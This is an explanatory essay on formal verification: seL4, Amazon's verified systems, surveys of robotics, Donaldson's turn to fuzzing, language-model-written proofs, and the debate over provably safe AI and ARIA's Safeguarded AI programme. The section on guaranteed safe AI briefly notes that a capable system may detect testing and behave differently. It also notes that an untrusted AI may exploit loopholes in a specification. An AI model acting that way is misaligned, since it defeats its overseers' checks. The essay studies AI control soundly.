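A shield can tolerate some errors in its model. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against unsafe states needs only a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. The list can include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every one that does. If the model allows the wheels to slip and they never do, the shield is merely stricter than necessary.

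Even a simple model can be hard to write correctly. For the 2022 maze and momentum experiments, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one. Their models described two points on a grid, a much simpler system than a warehouse with people and forklifts.

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) proposes learning the shield when neither a model nor a safety specification is available. The method covers cooperative agents that see the full state. It removes the work of writing a model but leaves nothing to check the shield against, and agents may have to experience some failures before the shield can learn to prevent them.

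## Deployed verification, practitioners' reports and the dispute over AI safety

Some organisations have relied on formally verified software for years. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification forbids, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

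The proof is much longer than the program. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of code and 32,000 lines of proof. A study of the seL4 proofs and other large ones suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

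People verified both systems by finding invariants, like the one about the even sum in the corridor, and proving that every step preserves them, without listing the states. This avoids state-space explosion but takes a lot of human labour, and changes to the program take more. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, reverifying the kernel took about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979, when they saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original.

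### What the deployed proofs leave out

The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the C compiler, the boot code and some assembly code were correct. It made no assumptions about the application programs, so it holds whatever requests they make. If a warehouse robot's controller runs on seL4, another program can't overwrite the controller's memory without permission, but the controller itself may still drive the robot into a wall.

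CompCert's proof covers the translation, so any mistake in the source program will also be in the compiled program. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, had found hundreds of bugs in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. In 2011 its developers reported that after about six years of processor time they could find no wrong translations in the latest version of CompCert. They had found some in earlier versions, in parts the proof didn't cover.

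*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how Amazon engineers wrote designs for distributed systems in the specification language TLA+ and ran a model checker on small versions of them. In the database DynamoDB, the checker found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps. The engineers checked the designs, not the code, so a programmer could still implement a correct design incorrectly. They also had no practical way to use the method on gradual slowdowns that emerge when many machines interact.

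Amazon later verified the code of its authorization engine, which decides about a billion times a second whether a customer's policies permit a request. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how the team wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java. Before deploying it in 2024, they compared its answers with the old engine's on 10^15 real requests. They needed this test because a proof can show that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches what customers rely on.

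| System | What the engineers verified | Partial information | Independent decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code matches its specification | None, since the kernel has access to all its own data | One kernel; applications may do anything |
| CompCert | The translation preserves the program's behaviour | None, since the compiler reads the whole program | One |
| Amazon's TLA+ designs | Small versions of the design keep their required properties | Each server knows only its own data and the messages it has received | Several servers, all with rules fixed in advance |
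| Amazon's authorization engine | The code matches its specification | None, since the engine receives the request and the policies | One |

Of the four cases, Amazon's distributed systems most resemble a team of robots. Even there, the engineers had already written each server's rules, and the model checker had access to the full state. State-space explosion was still a problem, but the checker did not have to search for strategies that agents with limited information could carry out. None of the four cases therefore tests the problems that are undecidable for teams.

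### Proofs that break after small edits

Dafny needs far less handwritten proof than a proof assistant. The programmer writes the specification and some hints, such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver looks for the rest. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver with arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. Its heuristics depend on the exact form of the formula it receives, so renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a proof fail, although the meaning of the program hasn't changed.

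Donaldson cites reports from Amazon that verified code in production projects stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. In the authorization engine, the problem grew with the amount of code until it delayed deployments. A failed proof also gives the programmer little guidance about what to change. The engine has a single decision-maker and no hidden information, so this obstacle to scaling is separate from those in the theorems.

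### What researchers report about robots

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) covers 181 research papers on formal methods for robots published between 2007 and 2024, selected from 20,764 search results.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Combinations of different formal methods | 31 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
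| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Specification only | 6 |

Model checking appears in 72 per cent of the papers, so researchers still use it widely despite state-space explosion. Runtime verification has become much more common since 2013. Theorem proving has also grown in recent years, and Azaiez and colleagues suggest that researchers may use it to make up for the limits of model checking. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a component based on machine learning.

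The survey's search method makes these counts less reliable. The search terms included "model checking", "runtime verification" and "theorem proving", which favoured papers that used those terms. The researchers left out the databases Scopus and Springer Link because they didn't support the search method. They could also retrieve at most 999 results from Google Scholar. Springer publishes the proceedings of several major conferences on formal verification, so the survey probably missed relevant work.

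Even a complete survey of published work couldn't show how often verification succeeds, because researchers rarely publish cases where the model checker ran out of memory. A count of papers also doesn't show how many states the models had, how long the work took, or whether anyone used the robots afterwards. Azaiez and colleagues have left the analysis of multi-robot systems for a later paper.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes engineering practice more directly. It came out in June 2026 but grew out of a workshop with 30 participants two years earlier, so it mostly reflects views from before the latest language models. Farrell and Luckcuck also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the two publications are not fully independent.

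The participants found the clearest successes in constrained environments such as closed factories and warehouses. There, engineers can limit where the robots go, what they do and which people they encounter. They thought engineers still largely lacked a way to ensure that the properties of a whole system hold when it combines symbolic reasoning, machine learning and physical parts.

The discussion drew on 11 case studies. In one, researchers verified the software of a robotic arm that grasps space debris. They wrote 20 requirements, checked the software with Dafny and added runtime monitors. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation were difficult to meet on the real hardware. The participants call this difference between simulation and hardware the reality gap, and it limits how much confidence a proof about a model can provide.

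Another case used a simulated warehouse with a floor robot, an overhead gantry robot and four automated vehicles. The formal check used a runtime monitor and covered one property, the distance between the gantry robot and a person. A French Army challenge, in which people in a vehicle direct several robots in the field, was the closest case to a team whose members have different information. Its open questions include how to guarantee that a robot retraces its path when it loses contact. Farrell and colleagues describe the evidence from this case as preliminary.

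In their roadmap, they expect shared benchmark cases within ten years, and languages for describing what each component assumes and guarantees in 10 to 20 years. They expect systems that verify themselves, and broad acceptance by regulators, to take more than 20 years. These dates are the participants' judgements, not derived from measured progress.

### What experts thought in 2020

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 170 prominent experts about the state of the field, and 130 replied, including Emerson and Sifakis. When asked to choose up to four urgent research priorities, 70.0 per cent of respondents picked scalability (more efficient verification algorithms), 68.5 per cent picked usable software tools, and 65.4 per cent picked integration into ordinary software engineering.

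Scalability came first by a margin of two people. Two-thirds of the experts agreed that academics put too little effort into usable and robust tools, and many said this was because universities reward new publications more than software maintenance.

All the experts surveyed expected formal methods to improve safety, definitely or probably, and 60 per cent expected them to make software development cheaper. But the organisers had invited people who had built careers in the field, and engineers who had tried formal methods and given up might have answered very differently. Even among these experts, about 38 per cent thought trustworthy systems were definitely or probably possible without formal methods, and several gave aeroplanes as an example. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates language models that can write proofs.

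### Why Donaldson turned to random testing

In his November 2026 account of his career, Donaldson says he worked mainly on formal methods for 12 years and then moved to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of random inputs. He attributes the limited use of formal methods almost entirely to scale, by which he means four different problems: proofs are long, automatic algorithms run into state explosion or undecidability, research tools can't handle real programming languages, and few people have the skills to do the work as a team.

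His largest verification project, GPUVerify, looked for data races in programs for graphics processors. Thousands of threads run such a program at the same time, and a race occurs when two of them use the same memory location in an uncontrolled order and at least one writes to it. Modelling all the threads would be infeasible, but any race involves two threads, so GPUVerify checked an arbitrary pair and assumed that the others might have written anything to shared memory. An engineer could check for robot collisions in a similar way, by modelling an arbitrary pair of robots and allowing the others to do anything.

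This abstraction is sound, but it raises false alarms when safety depends on what the other threads do. GPUVerify handled most programs in the benchmark collections that Donaldson's team could find, and found several real races. But the team had to guess loop invariants automatically, and a user whose program didn't fit the guesses got a warning that looked just like one for a real bug. Switching solvers could also change the running time dramatically. Donaldson concludes that the unpredictability of the automated reasoning limited the tool more than the size of the programs did.

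His first fuzzing project then found more than 50 bugs in compilers for graphics processors, with no false alarms. In a later project, GraphicsFuzz, he faced the oracle problem, which is how to recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. Different graphics processors may legitimately draw slightly different images, so no single image is correct. GraphicsFuzz rewrote each program in ways that shouldn't change its meaning, ran both versions on the same device and compared the images. A large difference indicated a compiler bug.

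The same idea would work for a warehouse's route planner, even if nobody knows the shortest route. The planner should find routes of the same length on a map and on its mirror image, and it has a bug if the lengths differ.

GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver the team tested. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Google bought Donaldson's company in 2018 and used the technique to extend an industry test suite. Fuzzing scales well because it runs the real program and stores no state space, but for the same reason it can't show that no bugs remain. The number of bugs it finds also depends on how many the software had.

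Donaldson has kept using formal methods on small problems. His group wrote a model of the rules for the graphics language SPIR-V and had a tool check every example up to a certain size. The errors all appeared in fairly small examples. After fixing them, the researchers searched far larger examples and found no more errors, which suggests but doesn't prove that even larger programs would reveal none.

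Fuzzing also finds bugs in verification tools. Random programs from Csmith exposed 50 bugs in the analysis platform Frama-C. The fuzzer Equifuzz found errors in commercial tools that hardware companies use to approve chip designs, including cases where a tool "proved" something false. Such errors are a reason to check each proof with a small, separate program, as the hardware competition does with its certificates.

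### Proofs written by language models

Donaldson thinks that language models have changed some of his four problems much more than others.

| Problem | What language models change, according to Donaldson |
|---|---|
| Length of proofs | Models can write proofs and invariants, and a checker rejects the wrong ones |
| Limits of algorithms | Little fundamental change, but models can repair proofs that break after small edits |
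| Tools for real languages | Prototypes become much cheaper |
| Skills and teamwork | People need less expertise, and models can help keep proofs up to date |

His main argument about proofs is that the model can be unreliable as long as the checker is reliable. He reports a clear improvement in late 2025, when he used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sizeable proof in the proof assistant Lean, which he had never used before. This is one researcher's experience, and he now leads a project that depends on the approach.

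Broader measurements partly support Donaldson. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. On the simpler task of only completing proofs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The tested models are older than the one that impressed Donaldson, so the figures are probably out of date. But most of the tasks involved small programs, and a high score on them doesn't show that a model could write or maintain 165,000 lines of connected proof.

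Donaldson is less optimistic about automatic algorithms because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". That is true, but a proof based on a short invariant doesn't require exploring the state space, so a model that finds such an invariant can avoid state-space explosion. The small neural networks that Giacobbe and colleagues trained already do something similar for circuits. Donaldson's problems of proofs and algorithms therefore overlap, and progress on the first can help with the second.

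AI help is limited because some systems may have no short invariant, and then the proof itself can be enormous. When team members have different information, an AI might find strategies that work for a particular warehouse and prove them correct. But no AI can do this for every team or recognise every case in which no such strategies exist, because the problem is undecidable.

A checker also can't detect that someone has proved the wrong statement, which could happen when language models mistranslated plans into logic. Donaldson therefore recommends carefully reviewing and testing specifications, especially if an AI writes both the specification and the proof.

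### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Several researchers want to use formal verification to control powerful AI systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
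- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

This has the same structure as model checking, except that the model includes the outside world. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Supporters argue that tests alone aren't enough for a very capable system, because the system may behave differently in untested situations or detect that it is being tested.

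Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that finding a proof may take enormous intelligence, but a short and simple program can check it. People could therefore ask a powerful AI that they don't trust to write a program together with a proof that it is safe, and run the program only if the proof passes. No amount of intelligence can produce a valid proof of a false statement. For the same reason, the proof would protect the program against attackers who are more intelligent than its designers.

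### Objections about the world and the specification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. According to figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would then have reduced the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

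He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He writes that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so even if every cell were that simple and none interacted, simulating them for one year would take about 10^18 times as much computation.

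A model also needs data about the starting state. In 2024 Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. For some threats, nobody can define the harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a specification that forbids misinformation would have to define which uses of true information count as misinformation.

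In a reply to Dickson's post, a reader accuses him of attacking a claim nobody made. The proposals include DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a provable time limit or off switch, neither of which requires simulating a human body. Dickson also says the supporters aim for failure rates of zero, but in the passage he quotes, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a risk "below a conservatively specified bound".

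Like the model behind a shield, a conservative world model can safely include events that never happen, which makes the modelling much easier in some cases. But if it includes too many of them, no action may be safe under the model, and the system would have to refuse nearly everything.

Narrower specifications also protect against less. Checking against a list of known pathogens is easy and would prevent some attacks, but it would miss a new virus unlike any of them. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether enough narrow guarantees, together with other precautions, would prevent the outcomes people fear. Neither side has demonstrated its answer for a powerful AI system.

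Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic makes a similar objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares asking for a predictive model of harmful DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also expects that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

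### What the gap between finding and checking proofs can do

Dickson expects that AI won't help enough with these models until it is too late. Supporters reply that the limited use of formal methods so far is weak evidence about the future, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics. The results on AI-written proofs favour the supporters on proofs about programs. They matter less for viruses and brains, where people lack measurements and scientific knowledge as well as proofs.

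Relying on easy proof checks also assumes that the specification has no loopholes. An untrusted AI that searches for any program that satisfies the specification may exploit a loophole, as the robots did when they trapped the forklift, and its program would still pass the check. If people can't write a good specification, a more powerful proof-writer could make the problem worse.

Another dispute concerns undecidability. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors argue that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it will cause harm. Many press reports presented this as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes that reading.

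The theorem means that no algorithm can verify every program, or even every kernel, but designers can choose to build one that they are able to verify, as the developers of seL4 did. This is harder with a large neural network, because nobody knows how to train one that is both highly capable and easy to verify.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main public attempt to develop guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Donaldson describes the programme's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, in which ARIA wrote that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" and asked teams to use AI to build security-critical software components that are ready for real use and have machine-checked proofs of their most important properties.

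This call applies the idea of untrusted proof-writers to software, where the critics have the fewest objections. Software has exact rules, and its designers can often specify what it should do without modelling human bodies or societies. A successful software project wouldn't show whether the approach also works for physical systems.

Keystone, one of the funded projects, is a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Donaldson and his colleagues want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. The software has an unusually clear specification, because a language model computes each next token from its parameters and the preceding text by a fixed mathematical function. Servers use many shortcuts, such as reusing earlier calculations and processing several customers' requests together, and the team has to prove that these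 don't change the result.

The project has only recently begun. If it succeeds, it could rule out some serious failures, such as one customer's data leaking to another on the same processor. But the proof would cover only the software around the language model, so a model running on a verified server could still give dangerous instructions.
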